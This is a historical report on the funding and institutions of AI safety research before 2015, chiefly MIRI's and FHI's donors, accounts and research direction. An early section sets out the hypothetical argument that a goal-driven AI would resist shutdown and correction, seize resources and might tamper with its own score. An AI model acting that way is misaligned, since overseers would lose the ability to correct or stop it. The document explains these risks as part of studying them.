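# Funding and Institutions of AI Safety Research Before 2015, and How the Field Grew Afterwards

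## What counted as AI safety research before 2015, and who did it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some of it deals with existential risks, which are dangers that could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never regains its long-term potential. AI systems far more capable than people might slip out of human control and cause such a catastrophe. Before 2015 few people worked on this danger, and most who did belonged to two small institutes. These were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. A handful of private donors paid for most of the work. The field has since gained far more money, people and published papers.

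### The worry about badly specified goals

A computer system pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, borrow an example from Stuart Russell's textbook on AI. A robot vacuum cleaner is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its own container. The best way to follow this instruction is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over, so the designers should have asked for a clean floor instead.

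A badly specified goal is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner, but Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, asked in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) what it would mean in a machine much more intelligent than its makers. In one of his scenarios, an AI running a factory is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. The scenario also appears in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell stressed that the AI could do this even if it understood what people wanted, because it would be pursuing, very effectively, the exact goal they gave it.

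According to the argument, such a machine would also resist correction because of its intermediate goals. More resources help with almost any task, and a machine can't finish its task if someone switches it off. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody programmed it to do either. Russell and colleagues listed this problem for long-term research, along with the design of "corrigible" systems, which would let people stop or repurpose them.

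The Singularity Institute called its hoped-for solution "Friendly AI", meaning a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humans. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features he thought such an AI would need.

Each step of the argument is open to doubt, and GiveWell listed several ways it might fail. The argument assumes an AI that reasons across very many domains and acts as an agent, scoring possible actions by their predicted consequences. Narrower tools might come first and radically change the situation. An AI with a bad goal might also satisfy it by tampering with its own score, without affecting the rest of the world. GiveWell called the argument highly speculative but still thought the stakes were large enough to justify preparing.

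### A narrow and a broad sense

In the narrow sense, AI safety research is work done expressly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. In the broad sense, it is any research that could make AI systems safer, whatever the motive. Below, the term has the narrow sense unless otherwise noted. Because the narrow sense depends on the researcher's purpose, two people could prove the same theorem and only one of them would be doing AI safety research.

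*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the site of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, covers only organisations that work explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It leaves out research on verification and control in mainstream computer science, partly because the relevance of that work is harder to judge and its budgets are harder to find. By this definition, two institutes, FHI and MIRI, did almost all the AI safety work in 2014.

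Russell and colleagues defined the field much more broadly. Their research priorities, drafted with help from people at a 2015 conference, include four technical areas. Verification concerns whether a system meets its formal specification, and validity concerns whether a system that meets it might still behave badly. Security concerns tampering by outsiders, and control concerns what people can do once a faulty system is already running. The priorities also include questions of law, ethics and labour economics.

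A 2013 paper shows how much the choice matters. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) set out to prove properties of the software that makes decisions in a robot or a satellite. They used model checking, in which a program searches exhaustively through the states that another program can reach. Because nobody can completely model the world in which a robot acts, they gave up on proving that nothing bad will ever happen (□¬bad). They proved a weaker statement, that the software never *believes* that something bad happens (□B¬bad). The box means "at all future moments", and B marks the information that the software holds about its situation.

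They applied the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites in low Earth orbit and a car's cruise control. For the car, they proved that the software accelerates only when it has classified the distance to the car ahead as safe. Whether that classification is correct depends on the sensors and the distance formula, which they took as given. Checking one property for a single satellite whose thrusters might fail covered 16,609 states and took an hour and nineteen minutes.

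They justified this work by saying that autonomous systems are often safety-critical or mission-critical and that verification methods had fallen behind. Their cases involve car crashes and failed missions rather than extinction, so the paper is clearly AI safety research in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Russell and colleagues cite it as a way around the problem of modelling the real world.

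The paper has five authors, at Liverpool and Sheffield. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, that FHI in its early years had three salaried researchers besides its director. Authors of a single paper are not full-time staff, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. Russell and colleagues also mention an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, and two programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency. If work like this counts as AI safety research, the field before 2015 was sizeable and some of it was government-funded; otherwise it consisted of two institutes and a few individuals.

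The narrow sense is useful for asking who was trying to prevent a catastrophe and who paid them. It is a poor guide to how much useful knowledge existed, because it leaves out work such as verifying cruise control, whose methods may one day help with more dangerous systems. The broad sense includes that work but has no clear boundary, and someone could stretch it to cover much of software engineering.

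The use of the term "AI safety" has also changed. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (January 2025 version) describes AI safety as a field concerned with preventing negative outcomes from AI systems, which would include a great deal that AI Impacts left out. A change of definition can therefore look like growth in comparisons of 2014 with 2024, especially in counts of papers.

### The organisations

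By the end of 2014 six organisations had taken up the question in some form.

- 2000: the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, an independent American charity.
- 2005: the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group inside the University of Oxford.
- 2011: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a project under the legal umbrella of a larger American non-profit.
- 2012: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre of the University of Cambridge.
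- 2014: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston.
- 2014: the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a programme of Stanford University under a standing committee.

Some of these dates are less certain than they look. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the Singularity Institute to 27 July 2000, but it puts the launch of CSER in 2013, while Sandberg puts it in 2012. The Singularity Institute could not offer donors a tax deduction until spring 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it had become a public charity.

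The list also makes the field look larger than it was, because most of these bodies spent only part of their effort on AI. Even the Singularity Institute is hard to classify in its early years. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to see the AI's goals as a problem, and the institute then turned most of its research towards that problem. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax returns up to 2006 still gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A plan to build such an AI safely fits the narrow definition only if the definition is read generously.

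FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and the institute had to seek academic grants for topics it cared about less. Sandberg dates its shift to AI to around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk the year before, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

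Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI after meeting at a conference on risk analysis. It has never been a separate legal entity of the usual kind and works through a fiscal sponsor, which it describes as an umbrella organisation for projects that are too small to justify standing alone or whose organisers would rather leave the administration to someone else. GCRI studies global catastrophe in general, and CSER likewise studies all risks of human extinction. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director.

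The Stanford study is broader still. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) lists eighteen topics for it, including privacy, the philosophy of mind, and loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about AI.

Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures and is now called Coefficient Giving, made its own list of groups concerned with global catastrophic risks. The list included a few others, such as the Lifeboat Foundation. Open Philanthropy described the whole set as quite small, and FHI and MIRI as the largest groups in it, each with a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

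### Mainstream computer science and the panel of 2008–09

AI researchers at universities and companies mostly stayed out of this work. The best record of what leading researchers thought comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. None came from the Singularity Institute or FHI, although the panel's remit explicitly included the loss of human control over intelligent machines.

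Nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI researchers were openly calling their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about a large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and turning attention back to shorter-term problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI.

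Still, the members felt that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computational systems, to minimise surprises. Some also wanted technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was. So a group of prominent AI researchers supported safety research in the broad sense while doubting the premise of the narrow one. Russell and colleagues later quoted this passage, including its scepticism, when they argued for long-term research.

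It is hard to know how evenly the panel held these views, because the chairs' interim summary recorded no votes and named no dissenters, and its word "overall" can hide disagreement. Selman's recollection does fit the summary. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, he wrote that the panel had felt no high urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. He thought that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, chiefly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. They still had no consensus on what to do about it. In August 2015, GiveWell found that people with substantial machine learning expertise had done very little of the existing work in the field.

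### The evidence and its weaknesses

An organisation's public records depend largely on its legal form. All but the smallest American charities have to file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. FHI and CSER were parts of British universities and did not have to file one. Budgets also leave out the work of volunteers, on whom FLI relied at first.

Tax returns are the most reliable evidence for this period, but they still need careful reading. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in its database of charity filings, has extracted figures only from 2010 onwards, so a reader has to open the forms for 2001 to 2009. People can also mislabel figures when they copy them. GiveWell gave MIRI's revenue for 2014 as $1,237,557, but on the tax return that sum, to within a dollar, is contributions alone. Total revenue was lower, at $1,127,845, because MIRI recorded a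 loss of $129,329 on assets it sold.

Estimates for the whole field involve more guesswork. AI Impacts estimated what share of an organisation's projects concerned AI safety, and assumed a flat cost of $300,000 for each researcher in industry. Under that method, a modestly paid researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI would seem to cost roughly ten times as much while doing the same amount of research. Regranting, in which one organisation passes money on to another, can also cause the same dollar to be counted twice.

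Participants' memories fill some of the gaps, but they can be unreliable. Sandberg warns that his history of FHI is biased and incomplete. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history in the magazine Asterisk, recounts a story that Bostrom won the founding money after sitting next to the donor, James Martin, at an Oxford dinner, but the details are now "hazy".

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
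|---|---|---|
| Accounts and donor records | Income, spending and some large gifts | Totals rarely separate AI safety research from an institute's other work |
| Funders' assessments | How an informed outsider judged an institute | One funder's opinion, which later events may overturn |
| An evaluated grants competition | Who applied, who won and what they produced | Silent on researchers who never applied |
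| Spending estimates | The rough size of the whole field | Definitions and guesses drive the total, and regranting can inflate it |
| Staff counts | How many people did the work | Someone has to guess the share of part-time and partly relevant staff |
| Publication counts | Growth in written output | The choice of search terms largely fixes the answer |
| Histories and testimony | Motives, and possible causes of growth | Faulty memory, and authors with a stake in the story |

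## Accounts and donor records of the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2014

For its first five years, the Singularity Institute could support little more than one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2012, donors were giving it more than $1 million a year. Much of the money came from a few people who had become wealthy in technology, especially Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb.

### Income year by year

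MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to a Form 990 for every year from 2000. Independent accountants reviewed the accounts for 2012 to 2014, which is a lighter check than the full audits that began with the 2016 accounts. The figures for 2010 to 2014 in the table below come from ProPublica.

Most of the earlier figures come from *SIAI* (2011), which examines the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009. Its author had no connection with the institute and had never given it money, but decided to donate after reading the returns. The author's praise for the institute's thrift therefore deserves some caution, though anyone can check the sums against the public forms.

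All amounts are in thousands of dollars. A dash stands for a figure missing from ProPublica's extracted data.

| Year | Total revenue | Gifts | Summits and other programmes | Net gain on assets sold | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–03 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2004 | – | – | – | – | – | 32 |
| 2005 | – | – | – | – | – | 95 or 165 |
| 2006 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
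| 2007 | – | at least 323 | – | – | – | – |
| 2008 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2009 | 632 | – | – | – | – | about 170 |
| 2010 | 915 | 756 | 159 | 0 | 645 | 440 |
| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 282 | 0 | 956 | 430 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 295 | 332 | 1,314 | 752 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 1 | 366 | 702 | 1,778 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 1,238 | 7 | −129 | 948 | 2,186 |

The year 2005 has two values because the 2006 return opens with a balance $70,179 lower than expected. *SIAI* suggests that the institute may have left about $72,000 of its 2005 spending out of one part of the form, and reports that the later returns added up. The 2009 revenue is the institute's own figure for gross receipts, and the 2009 balance is the balance at the end of 2010 minus the 2010 surplus.

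Over the five years with full figures, donors gave the institute about $5.0 million and it spent about $4.6 million.

### The founders' money and the search for a replacement

At first the institute's main backers seem to have been two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. They paid Yudkowsky a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned.

That arrangement ended in November 2002, when Brian Atkins announced that the couple could no longer give material support because of personal financial problems. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that he would need about $32,000 a year to live as before, which implies that the housing was worth roughly $8,000 a year. One earlier donor had covered the next four months. After that he would live on his savings, and if they ran low he would look for a job that left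 him some energy for research.

It is unclear how much the Atkinses gave in total. They don't appear in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which names only people who gave at least $5,000 and wish to be recognised. Robert Zahra, who gave $123,000 in 2007, doesn't appear either, so the list is not a complete record of early donations.

Yudkowsky doubted that large foundations would help, because their interests were too narrow, they took many months to decide, and their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He put more hope in small foundations whose founders could make quick personal decisions, and most of all in individuals, and he was right about this for more than a decade.

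Donations were still small in 2004. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first newsletter, named everyone who had given in March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200. Two people made single gifts of $200 each, and five others had pledged a combined $280 a month. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the institute raised $9,160, about three-quarters of it from Evans.

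Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, was also looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The same newsletter described a plan to build the world's first artificial general intelligence. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched gifts to the institute up to $100,000 in a drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. His contribution alone was about three times what the institute had held at the end of 2004. He joined its board of advisers shortly before the drive closed.

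In May 2007 Thiel backed a larger drive, which Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) advertised as a $400,000 matching challenge. The institute's returns for 2007 list gifts of $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel's $125,000 is less than half of the advertised total, so either the drive fell short or he paid part of the money later.

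Thiel was still the largest donor a few years later. In February 2011, several of the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky 2011). These were rough estimates. The institute's 2010 tax return lists $756,000 in donations, which would make Thiel's share about a third.

Thiel also introduced the institute to other rich people at a "Breakthrough Philanthropy" event in December 2010, where he presented it alongside seven other groups. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* describes his offer to match each guest's gifts, up to $1,000 per group. About 200 guests attended, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching money.

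The institute's other source of income was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the prospect of smarter-than-human intelligence. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped found it, and the first took place at Stanford in May 2006. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. Programme income, most of it from the Summit, came to $736,000 between 2010 and 2012.

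Little of this was profit. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, the conference first produced a surplus in 2010, and the staff told Karnofsky that it was only slightly profitable. It may also have reduced donations. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), some supporters bought tickets instead of donating, or gave less because they had bought one.

Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. The price is uncertain. The institute recorded net gains from asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, but ProPublica doesn't break either figure down. The sale of the Summit probably accounts for some of this money, and sales of donated cryptocurrency may account for some of the 2013 gain. Because total revenue includes these gains, it overstates donations in both years.

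### The theft of 2009

In November 2009 Amy Willey, an intern who had arrived two months earlier, discovered that a former contractor had been embezzling from the institute. The institute reported a loss of $118,803 on its tax return, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts and equal to about 70% of the money it had left at the end of the year.

Willey became chief compliance officer by the end of 2009 and chief operating officer in April 2010. The institute pressed criminal charges and, according to Timelines Wiki, eventually recovered some of the money. According to a comment beneath *SIAI*, new controls let directors check the bank accounts online at any time, and the board reviewed transactions at its monthly meetings. Three of the five directors were by then major recent donors, which gave them a personal reason to watch the accounts.

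Several commenters found the episode worrying. One called it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation devoted to existential risk had failed to protect itself against an ordinary risk.

### The year from March 2013 to February 2014

The institute became MIRI on 30 January 2013, and the twelve months from that March are the best documented of the whole period. MIRI counted from March because gifts from its winter drive often arrived as late as February. MIRI gave these approximate amounts:

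| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $525,000 | 32% |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 | 15% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 | 6% |
| Other individuals and corporate matching | $690,000 | 42% |
| Gifts in kind from Investling | $89,000 | 5% |
| Small schemes, mostly a credit card | $5,000 | under 1% |
| Grants | $0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **$1,659,000** | **100%** |

McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn together gave $875,000, about 53% of the total. Tallinn, a developer of Skype and co-founder of CSER and FLI, had been a donor for several years. McCaleb, who had developed the Ripple payment system, was new to MIRI and gave in Ripple's cryptocurrency, XRP.

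His gift is hard to value because MIRI recorded it at the market price on the day it arrived, and the price rose sharply soon afterwards. By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000, which was about 73% more than the $131,000 recorded for that portion. If MIRI could have sold all of it at the same average price, the gift would have been worth about $908,000 and the three donors' share would have been 62%.

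MIRI couldn't count on doing that, because the price might fall before it sold the rest. Cryptocurrency probably also caused its loss on assets sold in 2014, since its other investments gained about $97,000 that year. The $525,000 is a reasonable entry for the accounts, but MIRI could have ended up with a quite different amount to spend.

The choice of dates also affects how fast MIRI seems to have grown. It reported that its funding rose by about 75% from 2012 to 2013, but on its tax returns, which follow calendar years, contributions rose by only 32%. Without the gift from McCaleb, a new donor, the 75% increase would have been below 20%.

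MIRI went back to calendar years for its review of 2014, so January and February 2014 fall into both that review and the previous one. Adding the two totals therefore counts some gifts twice. MIRI also switched to accrual accounting in 2014, which records income when an organisation becomes entitled to it. This can change the year in which a gift is counted.

### How the institute found its donors

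Early in 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it. About 35 people answered. Twenty-one had read Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, or on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky set up in 2009. Another four had found MIRI through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010.

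About 70% of these donors came to MIRI through one man's popular writing, much of it about how to reason well rather than about AI. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who hadn't already spent time around these ideas or around effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. It decided to steer new contacts towards those communities before asking them for money.

MIRI's *Donor Story #1* is an anonymous supporter's account of deciding to donate. The donor came through LessWrong and thought for four months before giving anything. Karnofsky's public criticism of the institute in 2012 made the donor trust it more, because the donor found some of the objections weak and agreed with the replies. The donor worried about being biased, having first learned about the subject from Yudkowsky. The account may not be representative, since MIRI chose to publish it and people who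 found the criticism convincing presumably didn't become donors.

What finally got the donor to pay was a matching drive, in which a few large donors promise to double everyone else's gifts up to a limit. The institute ran these drives again and again, with mixed results:

- In February 2010 it was $11,840 short of a $100,000 goal on the last day, as Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, reported.
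- From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the largest donor in the 2004 newsletter, offered to match gifts up to $125,000.
- In December 2011 a drive for $100,000 started badly enough for an appeal to carry the title *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011).
- In summer 2014 a drive brought in about $400,000, half of it matching money from Tallinn, Evans and Rick Schwall.

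It is hard to tell how much money the drive added. The large donors might have given their share anyway, and the anonymous donor had already been persuaded before the drive began. The deadline could also have led donors to give sooner without giving more.

Matching drives were also useful because US tax law gives charities a reason to seek small gifts. To remain a public charity, an organisation normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public over several years, and one person's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. The institute received about $5 million in gifts from 2010 to 2014, so only about $100,000 from any one donor could have counted.

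The institute tried to find other income. In its December 2011 appeal, it mentioned plans to apply for grants and to promote a credit card that earned it money. Two years later, in the institute's best year so far, the card and similar schemes produced $5,000. MIRI had only begun to apply for grants in late 2013 and hadn't yet received any.

### What the money bought

In 2002 the institute's money paid for one person's work. By early 2011 it had four main salaried staff, who told Karnofsky that they earned roughly $80,000 (Yudkowsky), $60,000 (the president, Michael Vassar), $50,000 (Willey) and $36,000 (the researcher Anna Salamon). The institute also spent about $15,000 a month on a fellows programme, which gave visitors room and board and paid some of them an additional $1,500 a month.

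Yudkowsky was turning his essays on rationality into two books. Others at the institute were writing academic papers, partly to raise its standing, and the fellows were working on what it would mean for an AI to be friendly. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. The institute attributed its short list of achievements partly to frequent changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had started creating Flare, a programming language for AI, before deciding it was the wrong problem.

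After Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, the institute gave up much of its work outside research. In 2012 it moved its training in reasoning and decision-making into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). That November it held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, where researchers worked on mathematical questions about how an AI could reason reliably. It sold the Summit in December and took its new name in January 2013.

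Separating from CFAR shrank MIRI for a time, and its spending fell by 47%, from $1.31 million in 2012 to $702,000 in 2013. Some donors who had cared mainly about rationality training moved to CFAR, as MIRI had planned. Comparisons of the accounts before and after the separation can mislead, because the 2012 accounts still mixed the two organisations' finances.

MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined the research staff in April. That year it held only one research workshop of its own, so that staff had time to write up results and recruit. It also supported 14 local MIRIx groups, where mathematicians and computer scientists could study its research problems. About 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop by the time MIRI reviewed the year.

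MIRI spent less time on outreach in 2014 than before. It still published a short book on AI risk and hosted Bostrom at Berkeley on his tour for *Superintelligence*. It also published 54 interviews with experts, but decided mid-year that further interviews were bringing diminishing returns. Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others were now doing much of the publicity.

The accounts don't show how much MIRI spent on research and how much on outreach. Its 2014 tax return lists $184,805 in executive compensation, including $113,371 for Yudkowsky, who was a researcher as well as a director. He was also still writing his Harry Potter novel, which MIRI considered a surprisingly effective form of outreach. Dividing his pay among these activities would require knowing how he spent his time.

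Other costs are just as hard to classify. The staff told Karnofsky that the fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations, so it was research, recruitment and fundraising at once. The accounts also don't measure the quality of the work. MIRI's spending in 2014 would be $947,787 whether its theorems were important or useless, and Karnofsky's 2012 criticism was largely about that sort of question.

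### Planning around a few donors

The accounts show that the institute had $430,000 at the end of 2011, enough for about five months at that year's rate of spending. It had no endowment or long-term grant to fall back on if Thiel or another large donor lost interest, or ran into trouble as the Atkinses had. Offering a researcher a permanent job would therefore have been risky.

McCaleb's gift made the institute much more financially secure. MIRI took in $1.02 million more than it spent in 2013 and ended the year with net assets of $1.78 million, enough for about two and a half years of spending at the 2013 rate. Muehlhauser later wrote that the donation had let the research programme advance faster than he had planned. Depending on a few donors could therefore also help the institute, but he could hardly have budgeted for such a gift.

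MIRI set a fundraising goal of $1.7 million for the year from March 2014 and said it might well miss it. It soon decided to focus on recruiting researchers instead, and received about $1.24 million in contributions in calendar 2014. Thiel's foundation gave about $250,000, McCaleb about $105,000, and Tallinn, Evans and Schwall together provided $200,000 in matching funds. These five sources supplied about 45% of the year's contributions.

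A one-day online fundraiser called SV Gives raised about another $175,000. It attracted many new small donors, though $63,000 of the total was prizes and matching funds from people who wouldn't normally have supported MIRI. At the end of 2014, MIRI had three full-time technical researchers and net assets of $2.19 million, enough for more than two years at its then-current rate of spending.

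## Accounts of the Oxford institute and other university money, 2005 to 2014

FHI began with a multi-year grant, something the Singularity Institute never had before 2015. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, provided the money through a research school he had funded at Oxford. The grant paid for a few salaries and left the institute fairly free to choose its questions. To do more, FHI needed other funders, and the next ones often wanted research on subjects far from AI.

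### James Martin and the other funders

Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Martin wrote more than 100 books, including a Pulitzer-nominated study of how computers would change the world. In 2005 he gave the University of Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Julian Savulescu, a fellow philosopher, had told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Bostrom's share of the gift could support a few people for three years.

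The fullest account of FHI's income is a long footnote in the final report by Sandberg. It contains these amounts:

| Source | Years | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's school, first grant and extensions | 2006–12 | £1,300,000 | 30% |
| Martin's school, programme on future technology | 2012–14 | £1,200,000 | 27% |
| A private donor, for the same programme | 2012–14 | £225,000 | 5% |
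| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–16 | £900,000 | 21% |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 | 17% |
| **Total** | | **£4,385,000** | **100%** |

Sandberg also gives a rounded split for 2005 to 2016 of 60% from the school, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The amounts roughly match this, at 57%, 21% and 22% when the £225,000 is added to the other private gifts. If Sandberg had already included that gift in the £760,000, the total falls to £4.16 million and the split becomes 60%, 22% and 18%.

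Sandberg's split adds up to 100% without listing the European Union, which paid for FHI's first major project, or the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in a grants competition in 2015. Perhaps he left out competitive research grants. He doesn't report how much the EU paid, or how FHI divided the money with its partner in the project, Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Adding a missing £500,000, for example, would lower the school's share from 57% to about 51%.

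Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, gave an independent figure for 2013 in a conversation that GiveWell cites, describing an annual budget of about £700,000. Dividing each grant in the table equally among its calendar years gives £400,000 from the technology programme, £75,000 from its private donor and £225,000 from Amlin, a total of exactly £700,000. The exact match is partly luck, because grants seldom arrive in equal instalments and the sum leaves out the other private gifts. Still, it suggests that the footnote isn't missing a large source for that year.

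The same method gives only about £186,000 a year for the first Martin grant. That would hardly have covered a director, three researchers and their overheads for long, so the EU money was probably important in the early years.

If Amlin paid in equal yearly instalments, FHI received at most about £3.9 million (roughly $6 million) from the sources in the table over the nine years to the end of 2014. Donors gave the Singularity Institute about $5.0 million in the last five of those years.

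### How the money shaped the early work

Martin's school suited FHI unusually well. The school's other institutes dealt with more specific topics, and FHI's job was to look for long-term issues that cut across them. The school expected research to be relevant to policy, but it was willing to support the outreach this required.

The university's ordinary rules were more restrictive. FHI's three salaried researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. Candidates' research also had to make sense to faculty members from outside the institute, who sat on the appointment panels. According to Asterisk, staff also had to accept temporary contracts.

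ENHANCE, an EU project on human enhancement, ran from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford researchers studied cognitive enhancement, or improving mental abilities such as memory. According to Sandberg, they tried to produce what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions they cared about most.

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been done to satisfy grants.

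He quotes a LessWrong post in which the institute complained that without enough unrestricted money from private donors, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced the staff into less relevant work. The writer also worried that potential donors would see this work as a reason not to give, which would leave FHI even more dependent on academic grants.

The writer was defending FHI to possible donors and so had a reason to blame the grants. FHI's researchers were also interested in human enhancement themselves. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he and Sandberg had belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who wanted to improve human biology radically. Sandberg lists enhancement among the three main interests that emerged in FHI's first years. Still, the EU grant probably kept FHI working on the subject for longer than it would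 have chosen.

The complaint applies better to the Amlin money. Insurers relied on the same few imperfect catastrophe models, and Amlin wanted to know whether a shared error could make many of them fail at once, much as shared mistakes had caused failures in the financial crisis of 2007–08. The collaboration led to a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg found the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it on to another Oxford institute.

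Some of FHI's early work mattered to AI safety indirectly. Overcoming Bias, the blog that brought MIRI many of its donors, began as a group project that Sandberg counts as part of FHI's outreach. Hanson, an FHI research associate, later turned it into his personal blog.

### The turn to AI, 2009 to 2014

FHI's members had discussed AI as an existential risk for years before it became a core part of their research. AI was one of several topics at their 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. The institute also held a workshop in 2007 on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer, and published a technical roadmap for it the next year.

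The change began with the book that Bostrom started in 2009, when he found the problem of self-improving machines much deeper than he had expected. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts and wrote its own papers on related questions. By 2010 the institute was also winding down its work on enhancement because it had concluded that the field would probably matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophic risks.

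In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. Participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new. Armstrong joined FHI that year and Dewey in 2012. A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside a meeting of researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, with Stuart Russell as the keynote speaker.

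Much of the research from these years clarified the basic argument. In papers from 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. If they are right, people cannot assume that a machine will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

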